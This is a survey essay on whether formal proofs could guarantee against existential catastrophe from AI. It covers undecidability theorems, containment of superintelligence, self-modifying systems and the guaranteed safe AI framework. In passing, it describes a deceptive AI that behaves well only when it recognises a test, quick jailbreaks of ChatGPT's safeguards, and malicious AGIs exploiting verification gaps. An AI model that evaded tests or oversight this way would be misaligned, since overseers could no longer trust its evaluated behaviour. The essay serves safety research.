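# Formal guarantees against existential risk from AI

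## What a guarantee about humanity's survival would have to say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another permanent disaster of comparable size. Most work on reducing that risk involves testing AI systems, training them to behave better and monitoring them in use. A smaller line of research aims at a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a property holds, or fails with at most a stated probability, if a list of assumptions is true. Chip designers routinely use proof techniques, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry noted in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It is much less clear whether a formal guarantee could cover humanity's survival.

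Researchers disagree sharply about formal guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that mathematical guarantees are necessary for the most dangerous AI systems and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Roman Yampolskiy holds that nobody can fully verify the behaviour of an intelligent agent, a position that *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) traces to his 2017 work. Others want proofs as one tool among several. For example, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and five other researchers drafted for a conference, includes verification alongside risk assessment and monitoring. These views are hard to judge without first settling what the guarantee would state.

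### Three outcomes, and how precisely anyone can define them

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or do drastic and lasting damage to its potential to develop in desirable ways. From here on, an existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. A proof needs a mathematical definition, and some of these outcomes are much closer to having one than others.

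Extinction comes closest to a definition of existential catastrophe that a formal guarantee could use. In the strict biological sense, it means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors does not count. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves (2023) points out two complications. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. And if humans evolve into, or give way to, some other intelligent and sentient species, that need not be a disaster. A definition can handle both complications by setting a date and stipulating whether successors count. Greaves notes that no other existing definition of existential catastrophe avoids value judgements.

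Permanent disempowerment is vaguer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes it as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. People could still be numerous and rich. The paper represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't calibrate the scale, set a threshold, or specify how to count influence that only a few people hold. Suppose governments keep the legal right to overrule their AI advisers, but have not done so for thirty years and no longer employ anyone who could tell when they should. Reasonable people would score that situation differently, and a proof would first need a definition that settles the score.

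The word "permanent" raises a separate problem. Greaves imagines an observer writing shortly after an AI-backed dictatorship has taken over the world. The observer cannot know whether the dictatorship will last, and if it falls after ten years, the takeover was not the permanent loss it appeared to be. The difficulty comes from the logical form of the claim. "Humanity does not go extinct" has the form *this never happens*, while "Humanity does not lose control for good" has the form *whenever people lose control, they eventually regain it*. Any record of history is finite, and Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved for computer programs that a finite record can show that a "never" requirement was broken but not that it holds, and can show neither for a requirement like "every request eventually gets an answer".

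Loss of potential is the hardest to define, because it compares the actual future with a better one that did not happen. Bostrom's examples include a civilisation that stagnates for ever and one that reaches technological maturity in a dismal, irreparable form. An obvious way to make "potential" exact is to equate it with the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves shows why that fails: a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best future possible, so on this reading humanity would have lost nothing. Her preferred repair uses expected value, the average of the values of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

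V(now) − V(C) > α × [V(now) − V(X)],

where V(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) is its expected value if C happens, V(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but would also accept 50%. The formula is exact, but its inputs are a theory of what is valuable and a set of probabilities for the whole future. Two people could work through it without error and disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

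A guarantee against extinction alone would be reasonably well defined, but it could hold even if humanity were permanently subjugated. A guarantee against all three outcomes would cover what people worry about, but someone would first have to make contestable decisions about agency and value on everyone else's behalf.

### A small guarantee: the lift that never moves with its doors open

A lift is a case where everything can be made precise. The NuSMV group, which develops a program for checking designs, published a model of a lift in a four-floor building. A controller receives the cabin's floor and direction and the state of the door and call buttons, and it sends commands to the engine, door and buttons. One requirement is that the cabin can move only when the door is closed. The group writes this as AG (door open → cabin standing), where AG means "in every state that the lift can reach,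 on every possible run".

*An introduction to model checking* (Merz, 2008) describes the checking procedure, which is simple in principle. The checker starts from the initial states, lists every state that can follow, tests the requirement in each one, and continues until it finds no new states. If a state breaks the requirement, the checker outputs the sequence of events that leads there. If none does, the search has proved that the requirement holds in every reachable state. Merz applied the method to a toy model of a lift, checking among other things that it never passes a floor where somebody is waiting. With four floors, the model had 6,151 states and the search took 0.38 seconds; with six, it had 194,556 states and the search took almost ten seconds.

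The example contains all the parts of a formal guarantee:

- The *system* is the controller.
- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world, in this case how the cabin and door respond to commands.
- The *specification* is the requirement about the door.
- The *proof* is the completed search, and the *verifier* is the procedure that carries it out.
- The *assumptions* are everything the proof takes for granted: that the model matches the real lift, that the sensors read correctly, that the verifier itself has no bugs.

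A system can satisfy its specification in ways the author did not want. A lift that never moves meets the door requirement, so Merz also checks that the lift eventually serves every request. An AI system that refuses every instruction would likewise be safe but unhelpful. A proof addresses only verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), which *The Singapore Consensus* separates from validation (whether they built the right system).

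Guarantees are usually most fragile in their assumptions. After an accident in Tokyo, The Japan Times' *If you can't trust the elevators* (2006) remarked that most people take it for granted that a lift moves only after its doors have closed. On 3 June 2006 a lift in an apartment building rose with its doors open, fatally injuring a 16-year-old student who was backing out with his bicycle. The official investigation, summarised in the Japanese transport ministry's *シティハイツ竹芝エレベーター事故調査報告書（概要）* (2009), found no fault in the controller or its switches. A short circuit had weakened the magnet that pulls the brake open, so the brake rubbed against its drum whenever the lift ran, and the lining wore away until the brake could no longer grip. When the cabin stopped at the twelfth floor and the motor cut out, the counterweight pulled it upwards.

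There is no sign that anyone had formally verified this controller. If someone had, using a model in which a stopped cabin stays where it is, the proof would have been correct and the student would still have died. Such a proof shows only that if the brake holds, the cabin never moves with its doors open. It doesn't establish whether the lift is safe once the brake fails.

A designer can respond by putting the failure into the model. In its files, the NuSMV group lists part failures, such as a door stuck open or a cabin stuck moving up, and checks which of them could make the cabin move with the door open. Allowing for such failures moves the model towards a sound over-approximation, which is a model that permits everything that can happen in reality and possibly more. Whatever is safe in such a model is also safe in reality. Once the model allows a brake to fail, the lift needs a second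 brake to be proved safe. After the accident, Japan made protection against open-door movement compulsory, and new lifts now have duplicate brakes.

A formal guarantee works well for a lift, because fairly few things can go wrong. Seshia and colleagues consider a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter, and where a model that permits too much produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. They suggest having the system monitor its own assumptions while it runs, so that it can react when one of them fails. A lift can react by stopping, but it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a society that had come to depend on its AI systems.

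### Proofs, bounds and estimates

People use the word "guarantee" for results of quite different strength, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept several of them as guarantees. An absolute proof shows that the specification holds in every case the model allows. It is absolute because it involves no probability of failure, but it still depends on its assumptions.

A sound probability bound is also a theorem, but its conclusion is a number that the true probability of failure cannot exceed if the assumptions hold. Take a lift with two brakes, each of which fails in a given year with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same year is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation for redundant sensors in a car. But if the same careless mechanic services both brakes, they may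 well fail together. Without independence, the premises show only that the probability of both failing is at most 1 in 1,000.

An estimate is weaker still because it is only someone's best figure given the evidence, without proof that the true value lies below it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one might conclude that its failure rate is probably under one per million miles. The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without a failure, and the usual 95% upper limit would be about three failures per million miles. The conclusion also depends on road conditions staying the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are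 used to such cars.

The probability of existential catastrophe can't be measured through repeated trials, so estimates of it rely on judgement. Bostrom reported in 2012 that 10–20% was a fairly typical figure for total existential risk from all causes this century, but added that such figures were heavily subjective and that the most reasonable one might be much higher or lower. He also pointed out that if an analysis puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a crucial mistake may be far larger, and most of the real risk then comes from the possibility of that mistake. A tiny proved bound is therefore a poor guide to how worried someone should be, unless they are about equally sure of the assumptions behind it.

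### Four scopes of claim

Guarantees also differ in how much of the world they cover. Four scopes matter here, from narrow to wide:

1. *A program's behaviour.* The lift controller never sends a "move" command while the door sensor reads "open". Checking this takes the code and a specification of allowed outputs, with no model of anything outside the machine.
2. *One AI system's effects.* The cabin never actually moves with its doors open, or an AI system never takes an action that injures someone. This requires a world model, because the claim is about outcomes.
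3. *The effects of all AI systems.* This includes systems from developers who proved nothing, the uses people make of them, and the ways they interact.
4. *The fate of civilisation over time.* Humanity survives and keeps its control and its prospects over a stated period, which depends on how people and institutions respond as well as on what AI systems do.

A proof about a program does not carry over to the program's effects, as the Tokyo lift shows. Proving one system safe likewise does not guarantee safety across all systems, for at least two reasons. First, other developers may not adopt the safe design, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are insufficient unless they are implemented globally. Second, people may do great harm with a system that works as intended. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss such misuse along with organisational failure and competitive pressure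 to deploy too early, and argue that these risks cannot all be represented by the behaviour of a single rogue AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how humanity could be disempowered by handing one decision after another to automated systems because they seem more reliable. Each transfer may be sensible on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could have changed course. Quite possibly, no AI system would break its specification at any point.

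The failure of one AI system doesn't imply the failure of civilisation. For an AI accident to end in an existential catastrophe, its effects have to spread, and attempts to intervene and recover both have to fail. A guarantee about civilisation might therefore not require a proof for every program, if someone could show that one of these later steps is impossible. But ruling out a step protects only against catastrophes that depend on it, and gradual disempowerment may involve no accident at all.

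The question, then, is whether anyone could establish a statement at the widest scope of roughly this form:

P(AI causes an existential catastrophe before date T, given assumptions A) ≤ p,

with a p small enough to be reassuring and an A that there is good reason to believe. An absolute proof would put p at zero. Separate bounds for extinction, disempowerment and loss of potential would be enough, since the probability that at least one of them occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, even when they overlap. Multiplying the three chances of escape would require independence, which Sienicki and Sienicki decline to assume. Fixing T makes the problem finite but doesn't dispose of permanence, because whether a loss is permanent depends on what happens after T. An assessor would need a substitute that refers to conditions at T itself, such as the absence of any realistic way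 back.

The alternative to such a guarantee is risk management, which means identifying risks, estimating how likely and severe they are, and reducing and monitoring them until someone judges the remaining risk acceptable. It does not require a proof that the remaining risk is zero.

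## Theorems on what no safety checker can do

The narrowest kind of guarantee concerns only a program's behaviour, and mathematicians understand this kind best. They have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and several researchers have applied this result to AI safety. The theorems are sound, but they do not support some researchers' conclusion that nobody could ever guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe.

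### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts from 1 to 100 finishes, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. He assumed that there was one and used it to define a program that finishes exactly when the procedure predicts that it won't, which is a contradiction.

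Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will. If it is still going after a year, it might finish tomorrow or never. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. Some cases are still easy, and a program that counts to 100 will clearly stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide such a property for all programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an AI agent ever acts outside an allowed set. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is shorter than 100 lines, which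 anyone can check.

### From halting to safety

Getting from halting to safety takes only a few lines. Pick a forbidden action, such as deleting a particular file, and take any program M with any input w. Then write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on w in isolation, so that nothing it does has an outside effect.
2. If that run ever finishes, delete the file.

The two-step program deletes the file if and only if M finishes, so it is safe exactly when M runs forever. Anyone with a checker that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem for any M and w by writing the two-step program and running the checker on it. Since the halting problem can't be solved, no such checker exists.

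Pérez-Acle bases an example on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His program checks each even number from 4 up for two primes that add up to it, and performs the forbidden action if it ever fails to find them. The program is therefore safe exactly when the conjecture is true. He describes the conjecture as an open problem with no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. He ran the program for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to about two million, and it never performed the forbidden action. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001.

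A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also prove this program safe. But no method can determine, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe. Most of the disagreement about these theorems is about the difference between proving one program safe and having a method that works for all programs.

### Harm and containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same reduction to harming people. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) could correctly report whether program R, run on input D, will harm humans. They then consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and afterwards calls HarmHumans(). This program does harm if and only if the computation finishes, so Harm would reveal whether any computation finishes. No algorithm can do that, so Harm cannot exist. They define containing a machine as blocking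 it when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise, so no algorithm can contain machines in every case.

Applying this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, requires an extra assumption. The machine must be able to run any program, its inputs must include everything those programs could take, and its language must contain an explicit operation that harms humans. Under that assumption, no procedure can tell, for every possible input, whether the machine will cause harm.

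This undecidability result is less restrictive than it sounds, because engineers can still prove how a program will behave on all inputs if it is built in a way that makes the proof possible. Consider an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. No procedure can predict, for every script, whether the script will try to delete a file. But if engineers remove the interpreter's ability to delete files, they can prove that no script will succeed. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that an earlier version of the result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

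Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can and do verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must be fully general and take the state of the world as its input. This may be true, but it is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and the theorem doesn't support it.

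### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who must decide, from the code alone, whether to run a program that an AI assistant has written. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. If the program does something forbidden, the certificate is the number of steps it takes to do so, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program that far. No system of certificates can cover every safe program, because it would also have to certify every computation that never ends, which is impossible. A sound system can certify a great many safe programs, but it will always leave out infinitely many.

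| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every breach? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for a fixed set of inputs and the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

Secrecy is harder than a plain prohibition because the gatekeeper has to compare two runs, one for each version of the secret. Outputs that have matched so far may still diverge, and if one run has published more than the other, the slower run may still publish the rest.

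A time limit removes the impossibility. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program does anything forbidden in its first T steps by running it in isolation for T steps and watching. However, Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, do roughly as much work as running them for the whole limit. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

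Safety is decidable in principle for any real computer because its memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory and no further input can be in at most 2^m different states, so if it has done nothing forbidden after 2^m steps, it has started to repeat itself and will never do anything forbidden. But this check takes too many steps to be practical, even for a tiny memory. A memory of 300 bits, which holds about 38 characters of text, has around 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

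All of these are worst cases. To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and passed it if nothing forbidden had happened. He determined whether each program would ever do anything forbidden from independent evidence, for example that it had halted, had returned to an earlier state or contained no forbidden instruction, and excluded programs that this evidence could not settle.

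Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. An eight-step test caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of the longest unsafe programs, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the entire collection, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none. The secrecy test still made errors on the longest runs, wrongly rejecting up to 0.37% of compliant programs of a given length. Each program it wrongly rejected published the same endless sequence in both of its runs, but at different speeds.

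So hard cases are rare among random programs. This offers limited reassurance about AI systems, because they aren't built by combining instructions at random, and Pérez-Acle stresses that his figures don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave.

The experiment does help clarify what a small error rate could mean. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best case is a checker with an arbitrarily small but positive rate of error. Pérez-Acle shows that even a checker that makes random choices cannot be right with a probability of at least two-thirds on *every* program, because it could be turned into a checker that is always right. A low error rate must therefore be an average over a stated population of programs, and it is informative about a particular AI system only if the system resembles that population.

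### AI systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can judge arbitrary AI systems, and they propose building only systems that are certain to halt. Their method uses a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A simple neural network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle apply the judge to all 2^L inputs and their outputs. This is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 fragments.

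Their less demanding alternative is to use the judge as a filter that checks each output before anyone receives it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system then meets the judge's standard by construction, however the network behaves.

Agents bring the difficulty back, because an agent runs a model in a loop, and the loop can run forever even if every pass finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps or a reward function with a time penalty that eventually outweighs anything the agent could gain. The counter looks safer to implement, since it works whatever the agent's goal, while the penalty works only if the agent actually maximises that reward.

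Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of the system decidable, which is too strong. A version of the Goldbach program could read a number n, check the even numbers up to n and then stop. It would halt on every input, but deciding whether any input makes it misbehave would still mean settling Goldbach's conjecture. Safety is decidable in the neural network example because, besides guaranteed halting, there are only finitely many possible inputs. Melo and colleagues do say that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

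In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita objects to the whole approach. He agrees that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed finite system is safe, although it may take impossibly long. But Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

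That is correct if the safety property is arbitrary. But an engineer usually has one property in mind, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not prevent mathematicians from proving particular statements about infinitely many finite structures, which they often do. For example, any connected network without loops has exactly one fewer link than nodes, however large it is.

### Whether certified safety survives self-modification

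Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee over all configurations because an advanced AI might rewrite itself, and nobody knows in advance what it would become. He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). The rule preserves safety at x if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. He then assumes three things:

- What the successor does depends only on what the original program does, and not on how somebody wrote it.
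- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.
- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

The first assumption means that whether safety is preserved depends only on a program's behaviour. The other two ensure that some programs have this property and others lack it. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no procedure can decide for every program whether the next modification preserves its safety.

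From this he concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. Lasting certificates would then be possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. The conclusion doesn't follow from his argument, and it is true of only some self-modifying systems. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the modification removes its answers on every input except zero. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe also knows that its successor won't be. The undecidability in this example comes entirely from not knowing whether the original program was safe. Under other rules, the successor's safety is undecidable even when the original program is known to be safe.

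Designers may also be able to choose the rule. Suppose a system can replace itself only with a version that has a machine-checked proof of safety, otherwise stays as it is, and cannot alter the proof checker. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme of this type and points out that the system has to pause while the checker works and must give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex.

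He also argues that supervising one AI with another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would be just as hard to certify. This worry is reasonable for a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the system will do, but it applies less to a proof checker, since checking a finished proof takes a much simpler program than finding one.

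### Designing systems for verification

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark advocates provably safe AI, responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems for verification from the start. Melo and colleagues regard their argument as support for that programme, in which engineers assemble AI from components with proven safety properties. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes much the same case against Alfonseca and colleagues. It points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. It adds that engineers could in principle build even a superintelligent system so that it doesn't run arbitrary subprograms.

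Another of Pérez-Acle's theorems makes the reply precise. A gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise every safe program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and no program it is obliged to refuse, and it doesn't matter which of the remaining safe programs are on the list. If O is the set of programs it must admit, P the set of all safe programs and A the set it does admit, the condition is

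O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that everything in O is in A and everything in A is in P. A gatekeeper that meets this condition and always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set A fits in between. If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, O equals P and the impossibility returns. If it has to admit only programs of some simple, recognisable form, it can do its job perfectly. One of his examples of such a gatekeeper in actual use is eBPF, which guards the kernel, or core, of an operating system. It admits only those extension programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm.

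The loss can be large. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible list, which admits only machines that contain no forbidden action anywhere, on every possible machine with three, four or five internal states. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, the figures were 35.3% and 10.9%. A better list would admit more safe machines, and exact methods can classify machines this small without any loss. The percentages illustrate how quickly a cautious rule can become restrictive as systems grow, but they don't measure a loss that undecidability makes unavoidable.

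The reply from design succeeds against these theorems, and engineers have produced proofs for substantial pieces of software. But the reply assumes that useful AI systems will be among the programs that people know how to verify. Today's most capable systems are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and nobody wrote them with a proof in mind. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a restricted program could tackle society's hardest problems, while CSER's researchers doubt that those problems require arbitrary computation. Neither group proves its view. CSER's researchers also concede that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are unpredictable in practice, which they call a great potential source of risk.

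### Permanent safety as perpetual motion

Yampolskiy's case for pessimism relies less on computability. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct it from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their reconstruction, controlling a superintelligence permanently would require a "perpetual safety machine", which is as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever created would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while improving, modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. The reconstruction also adds Yampolskiy's unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

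The analogy is too strong. Perpetual motion would break the laws of thermodynamics, which apply to every machine, but no known theorem similarly rules out permanent safety. A proof that a lift controller never sends a "move" command while the door sensor reads "open" covers all future time, as long as the hardware runs the program correctly. Demanding zero bugs may also be excessive, since safety requires only that no bug leads to catastrophe, and a filter or proof checker can be far smaller than the system it guards. The argument is more persuasive as a practical warning. Hardware fails, specifications turn out to be wrong and people keep changing their software, so permanent safety would be very hard to achieve even if it is possible.

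### What the theorems leave out

All of these theorems treat safety as an already defined property of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues name an operation HarmHumans(), and Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. But whether an email or a design for a molecule hurts anybody depends on what happens after it leaves the computer, so a proof about effects also needs a world model.

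The theorems do not model society, including rival developers, institutions that might catch a mistake in time, and people who gradually stop making decisions for themselves. They therefore can't rule out a guarantee about civilisation, which might rest on keeping accidents from spreading rather than on checking every program.

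## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to several research proposals for proving that an AI system's effects, and not only its outputs, are acceptable.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

In this framework an AI system counts as guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together give it a quantitative safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues add three conditions:

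- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier delivers a proof, a bound on a probability or some comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs towards allowing too much.

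The system's policy π assigns a probability to each possible action after any history. The specification ψ maps π and the world model m to a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system passes if this number falls in a permitted range. For instance, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the policy causes a death within a year, with anything up to one in a million permitted.

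The AI's outputs are used only if they pass this check, so nobody needs to understand how the AI produces them. One of the paper's examples is an AI that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to synthesise. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help make a pathogen or a toxin, and the verifier checks that each sequence's risk is below a cautious limit.

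Dalrymple and colleagues think something like this is necessary because tests can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on the system meeting similar inputs in use, and a deceptive system could exploit any difference by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

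### Degrees of rigour

The framework has a separate scale for the rigor of each component, so entries in the same row below, such as a level 3 specification and a level 3 verifier, are not comparable.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
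| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical rules with neural networks standing in for human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
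| 5 | None; the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have all audited | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, looking first where failures are likeliest |
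| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. For world models and specifications, the paper places existing research proposals on the scale and identifies which qualify, which may qualify and which fail. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

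The gap between levels 7 and 8 matters a lot in practice. A level 7 verifier would eventually find every failure, but if engineers stop it after a month, they can't quantify what it has missed. The general definition still accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system could satisfy it without anyone knowing how safe the system is now.

The highest levels are also not always the most useful. A level 5 world model makes no assumptions about reality, but hardly any claim about harm holds in every possible world. For example, there is a possible world in which a polite greeting sets off a bomb.

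Specifications have to define words such as "harm" precisely. As a starting point, the paper defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default, and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For example, an AI doctor might prescribe a drug that half cures a patient when another drug would have cured them completely. The prescription did no harm if the default is the untreated illness, but it did if the default is the usual standard of care. The logic is the same in both cases, so somebody has to choose the default.

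### Every relevant effect

The condition on the world model is the most demanding part of the definition. The model only needs to cover effects that bear on the specification, so if the specification is that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, it can ignore nearly everything outside the machine. If the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the model needs to cover many facts about the people who might follow the advice. If the specification is that a system never contributes to human extinction, the model needs to cover whatever people and other AI systems do with its outputs, for as long as the consequences could matter. Critics doubt that anyone could model a society well enough for that.

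The most ambitious answer is to build models that are provably sound abstractions of the laws of physics. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that the next revision of physics might make such a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories seem completely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can forbid the system from leaving those domains. This seems a good answer to Goertzel, but physics was probably never the weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on how human cells happen to be built.

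They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity would need an accurate world model to carry out complicated plans reliably, so such models must be possible. This is some evidence that good models can exist, but a verifier's model must cover every route to disaster, which is harder than being accurate about the one route an attacker takes.

### The claim that proof is the only path

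Tegmark and Omohundro, who both helped develop the framework, had earlier made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation and doesn't require trust in whoever found it, so people could safely accept proofs from an AI they don't trust at all.

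Their plan has three steps. First, AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms. Second, AI systems rewrite these as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Third, the industry adopts hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Secure chips would also enforce "provable contracts", which check that a physical action meets a formal rule before allowing it.

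Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to release a deadly virus. The attack would have to get past all four of their proposed barriers. The design program would not produce a sequence without a proof that it was safe, the data centre's chips would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesiser would require its own proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

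The claim that proof is "the only path" is close to true by definition if it means that only a proof can provide certainty. But Tegmark and Omohundro also predict that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very probably find and exploit the remaining weaknesses. No theorem establishes this forecast about attackers and defenders. The 2024 framework, which both co-wrote, makes a weaker claim. It accepts that researchers might obtain guarantees by making a system's own decision-making interpretable, and it recommends a portfolio of methods that includes ordinary testing.

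The barriers are also only as strong as the models behind them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys, along with a physics-based proof that the sensors work. This blocks known attacks, but it still relies on the physical model including every way of tampering.

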